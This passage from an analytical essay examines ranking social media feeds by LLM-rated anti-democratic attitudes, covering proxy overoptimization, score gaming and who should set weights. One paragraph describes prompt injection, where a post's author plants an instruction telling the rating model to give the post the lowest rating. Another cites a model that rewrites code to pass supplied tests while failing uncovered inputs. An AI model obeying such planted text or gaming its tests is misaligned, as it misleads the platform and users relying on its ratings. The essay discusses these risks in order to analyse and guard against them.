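At first, optimisation helps, because the original feed had too little revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, it makes things worse. The last step adds only 0.14 to the objective and lowers the total by 1.86, but the system still takes it because the objective gives no weight to diversity or well-being. A company that tracked only its objective would see steady progress throughout.

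Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimizing a fixed objective that omits some attributes settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also give conditions under which any such objective eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

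A feed ranker meets some of these assumptions. Readers' attention is limited, and the ranking formula omits a lot, including whether readers learn what their government is doing. A recipe would normally get the minimum total of 8 on the construct, so weighting it heavily could fill a feed with recipes and holiday photographs in the month before an election.

But the ranker can't optimise without limit. It can only reorder posts that people have already written, and once every post near the top has a total of 8, a larger λ has no further effect on them. People can also get political news elsewhere, which limits how ill-informed a feed can make them. A platform can also change the objective, as X did when it cut the weight on replies. The guarantee of disaster therefore doesn't apply to a feed, but a platform could still optimise past the point where the total value starts to fall.

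### From reordering posts to training a model

A system's ability to exploit a flawed score depends on how much control it has over what is scored. A ranker chooses among existing posts, authors can write new ones to suit the score, and a company can train a language model to produce whatever text scores best.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised increasingly hard against a proxy for human preferences. The proxy was a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use its scores as the target when they train a chatbot. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The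 gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. The fall was less severe when the proxy was larger or had more training data.

One of their two methods is very close to ranking. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score R then fits the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the distance between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. Its square is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly as n increases. The coefficient α is how fast the gold score improves at first, and β determines how quickly that improvement slows and then reverses as d grows. The gold score peaks when d is α/(2β).

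With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, R is 0.90 at n = 10, peaks at 1.25 near n = 1,400, and is still 1.16 at n = 60,000, the largest value the researchers tried. X chooses from about 1,700 candidate posts, so picking the one with the highest score would bring R close to its peak. With a worse proxy (β = 0.4), R peaks at about n = 12, and the entire gain is gone by n = 1,700. Reordering is therefore a weak form of pressure only if the score is reasonably good. A feed also shows dozens of posts rather than one, which makes the selection milder.

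The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself over many small steps, so the model can move much further from where it began. The gold score again rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional error of the normal kind can't produce a fall. Their example is a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

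These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation and substituted one model's preferences for people's, so the curves aren't estimates for current systems. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold for stronger ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, argue that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in an objective, with or without intent to deceive. In their example, a model rewrites a program so that it passes every test supplied but fails on an input the tests don't cover.

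If a company trained a writing assistant to produce posts with the lowest possible total, the assistant might learn to get an 8 for any message, including one that argues for annulling an election. The evidence that reranking reduces hostility would not be a reason to expect good results from training on the score.

### Authors who learn the rules

Authors can adapt to a ranking without reading the codebook. Those who happen to write in a style that scores well gain readers, and others copy them. Some will also deliberately test what scores well. Suppose members of a partisan group start calling their opponents "gardeners" instead of "traitors". Everyone in the group knows what it means, but a language model may take the word literally. The feed would then look calmer by every automatic measure, even though the members would despise their opponents as much as before.

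However, an author who changes her wording to suit the score isn't necessarily cheating. If the angry Democrat took the insult and the emotion out of her post about polling stations but kept its facts and accusation, its total would drop from 19 to between 9 and 12. If Republicans who read the new version felt less attacked, the ranking would have done what its designers wanted. But the total would fall by the same amount even if they felt no different, so the model's ratings can't be used to distinguish a real improvement from an evasion.

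A more direct attack is prompt injection, which Jia and colleagues name as a risk but did not test. A post's author includes an instruction to the language model, such as to give the post the lowest rating. Because the model receives both the codebook and the post as text, it may treat the author's instruction as if it came from the platform. The system that researchers used on X put up to ten posts in each prompt, so one author's instruction could in principle have changed the ratings of up to nine other posts. Rating each post separately would prevent an instruction in one post from affecting the others, but would require up to ten times as many requests.

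### Two changes at Facebook

Facebook has tried at least twice to rank posts by something closer to a social value. Bernstein and colleagues describe two attempts, drawing on press reports from 2020 and 2021. In one, the company wanted to encourage conversation between friends, so it ranked posts by "Meaningful Social Interactions", a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The change increased the spread of misinformation.

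The proxy failed in a way that resembles the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The combined measure counted comments and reshares but not accuracy, so a false story that started arguments among friends could score very well. Some of the conversations may still have been just what Facebook hoped for.

Supporters of borrowing constructs from social science can fairly reply that Facebook was only measuring engagement under a new name. A codebook for meaningful conversation might have helped distinguish a family sharing news of a birth from a family fighting over a hoax. But a friendly conversation about a hoax could still have scored well unless someone had thought to add a rule about accuracy.

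Facebook tried to downrank posts that users considered "bad for the world", but cancelled the attempt because usage fell. The account by Bernstein and colleagues doesn't suggest that the predictions were wrong or that people writing posts had learned to evade them. The limit here was commercial, since even a perfectly valid score has no effect if the company sets its weight to zero.

A commercial limit can also lead a platform to choose a bad proxy. Suppose a platform develops ten codebooks for hostility that agree equally well with human raters. It tries each for a month and keeps the one that reduces usage least. That codebook may well be the one that misses the hostile posts people most enjoy. The company would then have chosen its measure partly because of its errors, even though no one had written posts to game the score.

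### Whether a vetted construct lowers the risk

A borrowed construct usually comes with several indicators, which should make it harder to exploit than a single count of comments. For example, an author who learns to avoid insults can still be rated high on support for violence. Averaging several indicators can also cancel out some of their errors. If eight ratings are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the error in their average is about 35% of the error in one rating.

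The benefit of averaging shrinks quickly if the errors are correlated. If the correlation between them were .5, for example, the error in the average would be 75% as large as in a single rating. The errors in the democratic attitude model are very likely to be correlated, since one language model gives all eight ratings and emotion is a warning sign in every prompt. The woman who wrote the post about polling stations could lower seven of the eight ratings with one edit to her tone.

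A better argument for borrowing a construct is that it comes with a questionnaire. Jia and colleagues ranked posts by the model's ratings but judged the feed by how warmly participants felt towards the other party, a measure the ranking never used. People can fool the model by writing about "gardeners", but that doesn't make their readers report warmer feelings. A platform that optimises engagement usually judges the result by other measures of use, such as sessions per day, which can rise while people grow more hostile.

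Critics can answer that the scales were tested on people who had little reason to game them. A woman who tells a researcher that she feels warmly towards Republicans gains nothing by exaggerating, and no one loses an audience because of her answer. Decades of data collected in those conditions are weak evidence of how well a score works when it decides who gets read. The questionnaire could also become a target. If managers' bonuses depended on warmth ratings, staff might learn to send the survey just after a funny video. If users knew that their answers shaped the feed, political parties might tell supporters how to reply.

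Staff can fool themselves without such tricks. The main survey in the X experiment had a standard error of about one point. Suppose a platform used surveys of that precision to compare 50 equally good versions of its feed. By luck alone, the top-scoring version would appear about 2.2 points better than the average, as large as the whole effect found on X. The platform could discover the mistake by testing that version on a new group of people.

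The critics seem right about the score. A scale's long history gives little assurance that a machine rating derived from it will stay accurate once authors have a reason to game it. The critics are less persuasive about the questionnaire, which is at least a separate way to find out that the score has failed. It remains separate only as long as the people who tune the feed don't also tune it to the questionnaire.

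### Held-out measures and limits

The most useful precaution is probably to keep some measures out of the objective and away from the team that adjusts it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua formalize this idea. They represent what people want as a large family of requirements, each with a way of scoring failure, a set of situations in which it applies, and a threshold for acceptable failure. Developers train the system on some of the requirements and test it on others that were left out of training, much as a teacher uses new exam questions to check whether pupils understand the subject.

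Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is enough. Failure on each requirement runs from 0 to 1, and they average the squared amount by which it exceeds the threshold. Their simplest method uses 3,506 newly sampled requirements, with ten examples of each, to estimate how much that average differs between the training requirements and the whole family. The estimate is accurate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer requirements might be enough, but the democratic attitude model has only eight variables. The calculation also assumes that someone can sample requirements at random from a family that represents what people want. No list of such requirements exists for democracy, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing the requirements is an open problem.

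A platform could hold out a few very different measures as tests. It might ask some users to share money with a supporter of the other party, survey others about election rules, and have people rate a random sample of posts by hand. Holding out some of the eight variables would be worse. If the platform held out support for violence, for example, its feed would leave out one of the things it most needs to detect.

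The thresholds are useful by themselves because they prevent a good result on one variable from compensating for a failure on another. In a plain sum, a calm tone can offset support for rigged elections. If each variable has its own limit, improvement beyond that limit earns nothing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) cites a similar idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw reaching a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable bounds instead of maximising one number. A penalty that starts at zero and grows with the size of the violation would avoid the abrupt jumps of the four-variable rule on X.

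Limiting λ keeps the feed closer to the conditions in which researchers tested the score, but it doesn't make the score itself better. When Gao and colleagues penalised their language model for moving too far from its starting point, the effect was much like stopping training early, and the gold score was no higher at a given distance. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

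Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two further limits. One is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits. A platform could approximate this by moving hostile political posts below civil political ones while keeping the share of politics in the feed constant, so that recipes didn't replace political posts. But somebody has to know which omitted attributes to protect. The other limit is to optimise in small steps and revise the objective between them. Their model guarantees improvement only near the starting point, and only if the objective covers the attributes that matter most at that moment and the system doesn't waste resources. For a feed, this would mean raising λ a little, waiting for survey results, and then deciding what to change in the formula.

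The platform also has to keep revalidating the score, which means checking it against fresh evidence, for as long as the score is in use. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and collecting new judgements for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the gold score rises by an amount proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The extra rounds don't reduce regressional error.

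The checks should use posts that are near the top of the feed now, because their authors have adapted them to the score. A platform that kept testing on posts from January 2023 could report good agreement for years without testing a single post that uses "gardener" as an insult. Human raters looking for name-calling under the old codebook might miss it too, because they may not recognise the word as an insult. To find it, the platform would have to ask readers what they understood the posts to mean and how they now feel about the other side.

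## Who sets the value and its weight

Premise 7 is that someone may legitimately set the objective and its weight. Even if every rating were accurate and no author could game the score, a platform would still need a reason to push hostile posts down and a reason for how far to push them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which values go into a feed or who chooses them.

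People who agree about what a score measures may want different things from it, so better measurement can't fill this gap. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) calls this the principals axis of alignment, where principals are the people whose interests a system is meant to serve. A system can serve one group at another's expense even if its objective matches its designers' aims exactly and anyone can check how it works. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that.

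### Measuring hostility and choosing to reduce it

Political scientists are the right people to judge whether a scale measures partisan animosity, but their training helps much less in deciding whether a feed should reduce it or how much a reduction is worth. A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure and predict how far a drug will lower it, but the patient decides whether the result is worth feeling dizzy. A platform's users don't each get that choice, because its ranking formula applies the same weight to everyone.

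In the formula, λ is the weight given to the value. The angry Democrat's post about closed polling stations has a total of 19, which rescales to 0.69. With X's weights from 2023, a λ of 0.2 lowers the post's score as much as losing one expected reply per hundred readers. A λ of 1 lowers it as much as losing about five replies per hundred, and a λ of 3 about 15. The agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters is the same in all three cases, so it gives no reason to prefer one λ over another.

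Experiments on whole feeds can help more, because they can show what each setting would achieve. The figures in this table are invented.

| λ | Gain in warmth towards the other party | Loss of time on the site | Posts about official misconduct that leave the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 points | 3% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 8% | 70% |

Researchers could produce a real version of the table by testing several strengths of downranking, which neither the PolitiFeed nor the X experiment did. It would expose some poor choices, since few people would want a λ of 3 if it added only another half a point of warmth. But the table couldn't settle the choice between 0.2 and 1, because people who read the data correctly could still disagree. Someone who has lost friends over politics may think two points of warmth well worth the tradeoff, while a reporter who covers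 corruption may not.

Leaving the term out is also a choice, since it sets its weight, λ, to zero. A platform that ranks on engagement alone is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't show that any other weight is legitimate.

Measuring a value is also harder to separate from endorsing it than the formula suggests. Calling something "anti-democratic" condemns it, as calling it "cruel" does, so a researcher who decides what counts as anti-democratic is partly deciding what to condemn. Counting emotion against a post and giving eight variables equal weight are judgements of the same kind. These judgements are harder to notice than the choice of λ because they are built into the score.

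### An angry post about a real wrong

Jia and colleagues accept that anger can be appropriate in the face of injustice and that protest is part of political debate, but under their prompts, emotion counts against a post whatever its cause. If the author of the polling-station post is right that the Republicans on the county board closed the three stations to stop Democrats from voting, the post's anger could be appropriate and would still count against it.

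One reason to push her post down is its effect on readers. Republicans who might have opposed the closures will probably stop reading at "crooks", and some Democrats may come away disliking Republican voters who had no part in the decision. Her facts can still reach people, because the version without the insult and the emotion scores only 9 to 12. Another reason is that almost everyone who posts an angry accusation believes it, so a platform that exempted the true ones would have to rule on thousands of local disputes a day.

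The first objection to penalising tone is that it favours the board. If the board posted a notice saying that the county is consolidating polling locations to improve efficiency, the notice would score close to 8 and keep its place, while an angry complaint from a resident who can no longer vote easily would be ranked lower. The penalty falls most heavily on people with something to be angry about, since officials who got what they wanted can easily stay calm. Neighbours can also tell from the resident's anger that this is more serious than a change in library hours. If downranking delays her post until after the election, the effect is much the same as removing it.

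Content moderation has caused similar problems. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups posted about racist language used against them, and platforms mistook the posts for hate speech.

Jia and colleagues reply that an objective must balance several values instead of pursuing one. Here, a platform might add a second construct, such as public accountability, with its own score d and weight μ:

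S″ = S − λc + μd

If the post scores 0.8 for accountability, the new term cancels the penalty when μ is about 0.86 times λ. A feed with both terms would treat the post better, so the reply has some merit. But the balance depends on the ratio between the two weights, and the platform has one more number to justify. Jia and colleagues did not test whether such a balance works, because none of their new feeds included a second societal value.

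The case against downranking seems stronger for this post, mainly because she is angry with particular officials about something they did. The megastudy's questions on partisan animosity are about the other party's supporters, so a codebook could count contempt for ordinary voters and leave out anger at the conduct of named officials. But people could then make false accusations against a senator without penalty, and the platform would need another way to deal with those.

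### When one party behaves worse

The construct treats hostility from either party alike, but whether that makes it neutral depends on what the parties have done. Suppose officials from party A break election rules ten times in a year and officials from party B do so twice. Each breach draws 1,000 posts from the other side, 300 of them angry enough for the feed to demote. The feed then demotes 3,000 complaints about A and 600 about B, so the same rule benefits A more because A broke election rules more often.

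A defender of the construct can reply that it also measures support for undemocratic practices. People who defend the breaches show such support, so the feed should rank their posts lower too, and more of those posts will come from party A. This is a good reason to prefer the eight-part construct to animosity alone, but it relies on the variable that GPT-4 rated least accurately, with agreement slightly below chance. A model that detects insults but misses support for rigged elections would favour whichever party breaks the rules without insulting anyone.

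Adjusting the feed to demote equal numbers of posts from each side wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side posted more threats, equal numbers would mean excusing some of them. A fair comparison needs a judgement about the parties' conduct, which a measure of mutual dislike doesn't provide. It gives the same rating to a woman who dislikes a party because it tried to throw out her vote and a man who dislikes it because of how its voters talk.

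### Who might decide

Platforms have the simplest claim to this role because they already set every other weight. They hold the data needed to spot side effects, can reverse a mistake within hours, and give critics one organisation to hold responsible. Bernstein and colleagues encourage platforms to take a stance on which values to include. Jia and colleagues add a commercial reason, since measuring a feed's effect on society may help a company judge its long-term prospects.

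The objection is that one chief executive could decide how hundreds of millions of people argue about politics. A company may also choose the easiest way to reduce animosity in a feed. Bernstein and colleagues note that TikTok wants to be "the last happy corner of the internet" and that Meta says amplifying political content isn't the goal of Threads. Either platform could lower animosity by showing less politics of any kind, including news about polling stations.

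Researchers know the measures best, publish their methods and don't earn more when people scroll for longer. If they chose the weight, at least a company wouldn't have picked it to protect its revenue. But nobody elected them and users can't remove them. Their expertise would help them fill in the table of trade-offs, but not choose a row from it. Jia and colleagues seem to accept this, because they advise companies to keep consulting ethicists, policymakers and affected communities as well as researchers.

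The best argument for letting users set the weight is that they differ for good reasons. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that some people want to avoid misinformation, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it. No central setting suits both groups. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a platform could offer an opt-in "prodemocratic feed", which would leave free speech and free choice intact. Users who choose the weight themselves have also agreed to it, at least for their own feeds.

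But partisan hostility affects other people too, and those who contribute most to it may opt out. Suppose 60 of 100 users are calm and each see two hostile posts a day, while the other 40 are keen partisans who each see 20. If only the calm users switch on a feed that removes 90% of hostile posts, the total seen each day falls from 920 to 812, about 12%. If everyone used it, the total would fall by 90%.

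Opting out may reduce the feed's effect on attitudes less than its effect on exposure. As in March, downranking in Jia and colleagues' June experiment seemed to affect weak partisans (d = .44 with the researchers' ratings and .26 with GPT-4's) more than strong ones (.18 and .14), though the differences could again be due to chance. If the differences are real, strong partisans, who are the most likely to opt out, are also the people whose attitudes the feed would have changed least.

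People may also choose less selfishly than critics of user control expect. When participants in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study set their own weights, values concerned with the welfare of others gained 4.5 points in their feeds on average, compared with 1.3 for values concerned with personal success and status. The largest possible gain was 42.4. The participants were volunteers, so they may not be typical.

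Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much each user can adjust their feed, for example by letting people change how common a value is only within a certain percentile of the whole population. A keen partisan then couldn't fill their feed with only attacks. But somebody would have to choose the percentile and the default for people who never touch the controls, so part of the decision would still be made centrally.

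A participatory process could make that decision. Its main advantage is that it can give a say to people who never open the app but are still affected by hostility. Bernstein and colleagues mention combining democratic participation with a bill of rights, which could stop a majority from using the weights to silence a minority. A platform might choose a few hundred people by lottery, show them the trade-offs, and let them question researchers and people like the one who wrote the polling-station post. It might then adopt the median of the weights they want.

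The median is hard to manipulate. If five people want weights of 0, 0.2, 1, 1 and 3, the median is 1 and the mean is 1.04. If the last person asks for 30 instead, the mean jumps to 6.44 but the median is still 1.

A median still produces a single answer when people disagree. LaCroix warns that aligning a system with average preferences erases legitimate differences, and points to methods that try to keep them. In jury learning, a model represents several evaluators separately instead of averaging their judgements. A platform with users worldwide would also have to decide which public to consult. And people can vote for a value without getting it. Bernstein and colleagues cite research on what psychologists call institutional inversion, which found that household debt is now highest in historically Protestant places, where people once disapproved of debt.

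Legislation can bind every platform at once, so a company that reduces hostility need not fear losing users to a rival that doesn't. Voters can also replace the legislators who wrote the law. But a government with the power to define anti-democratic speech may count criticism of itself as anti-democratic. Bernstein and colleagues question whether the First Amendment would allow the US government any say over the values in a feed. They add that American legal precedent treats the chilling of speech as far worse for society than allowing most distasteful speech.

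A law that made platforms publish their codebooks, weights and test results would be safer than one that set λ. The most defensible arrangement would probably combine such a law with research on what each weight does and a public process that sets a range for users to choose within. Companies would have little reason to accept this unless forced to, and a public process might be too slow for a formula that changes every few months.

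### Other places to get an objective

Designers of AI systems can draw an objective from people in several other ways.

| Source | What it takes from people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Choices, such as clicks and purchases | Why they chose, and whether they are glad they did |
| Ratings of model outputs | Judgements about which of two answers is better | The reasons, and the views of people who weren't asked |
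| Written principles | Statements such as "be helpful" | How to apply them in hard cases |
| Values elicited from the public | What people would pay attention to in a difficult decision | Whether acting on it has the effects they want |
| Constructs from social science | Survey answers, and specialists' definitions | Whether people want a system to change the attribute, and by how much |

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. A woman who reads angry posts until two in the morning appears to prefer them, whether she is enjoying the debate or can't stop. People who rate model outputs compare answers more deliberately, but their ratings still record only which answer they chose. Preferences also don't include the reasons behind them, so a society's rejection of slavery would look like an arbitrary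 change of taste.

A value written down as a principle still needs interpreting. In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples, a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. When organisations collect principles from the public, they may also get slogans such as "Family Values", which can express loyalty to a group as much as a view about how to act.

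Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value," which would have enough structure to distinguish a value from an impulse or a slogan and to show how it applies to a new case. One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by a team that included their co-author Klingefjord. A language model interviews people about a difficult decision, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer leads them to describe what they would attend to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, because asking which outcome they prefer would divide them into two camps.

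Interviews like these could help with the polling-station post. People who disagree about λ might still agree that a feed should account for whether an accusation is specific enough to check, and whether an insult is aimed at officials or at their voters. Their answers could become rules in the codebook, each with a public reason. But Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, whereas feeds built on a construct have been tested in experiments with real users.

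### Whether constructs say whose values they are

Alignment researchers often do not say what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment. They report that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values a system should follow.

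These figures may exaggerate the field's reliance on preferences. Smart and colleagues searched for papers that cited any of four well-known ones, at least three of which are about training models with human feedback. Their readers also agreed only moderately on some questions, such as whether a paper defined value, where they gave the same answer 75% of the time, with an alpha of about .25.

Social-science constructs largely meet the demand for a definition. Anyone can read what the eight anti-democratic variables mean and which questions measure them, then dispute the wording. Constructs are less helpful for deciding whose values a system should follow. The megastudy's participants are a specific group of people who reported, among other things, how they felt about the other party, but none of the eight outcomes measures whether they wanted a feed to change those feelings. A construct can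 therefore define an attribute and show how common it is without showing that anyone wants a platform to alter it.

Smart and colleagues also want descriptions of how people live by their values in particular societies, which they found in only 3% of the papers. They criticise Schwartz's theory as individualistic and "ultimately monistic", meaning that it reduces values to a single scale, because it resolves conflicts between values by ranking their importance. This seems unfair to Schwartz, since a person who ranks caring above achievement still has two values. "Monistic" better describes a feed whose formula adds caring, achievement and expected replies into one number.

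### The same score with its sign reversed

A platform could reverse the objective by changing the minus sign before λc to a plus, which would rank hostile posts higher. The more accurately the score measures hostility, the better the reversed feed would spread it. The X experiment showed this on a small scale, when consenting participants who saw more AAPA posts became colder towards the other party.

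Jia and colleagues recognise that bad actors could use the method to spread harmful content or manipulate rankings. They reply that well-meaning platforms can use the same scores to detect harmful posts and monitor attacks. This is a reasonable answer about outsiders, because they can already ask a language model to write hostile posts. A published codebook gives them little extra help, and it helps the platform detect those posts. The reply is much weaker if the bad actor owns the platform, because the owner controls both the ranking and the monitoring.

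An owner who favoured one party could set λ to 1 for posts that attack that party and 0.2 for posts that attack its rival, without reversing the sign. Every rating could still be accurate, and average hostility on the platform could still fall. Users might not notice, just as most participants in the X experiment didn't.

Publishing the weights would make this kind of abuse harder, but published code doesn't prove that a company runs the same code on its servers. Outside auditors could check by putting pairs of posts through the live system, with the posts in each pair identical except for the party they attack. If posts attacking one party consistently ranked lower in the feed, the auditors would have grounds to demand an explanation.
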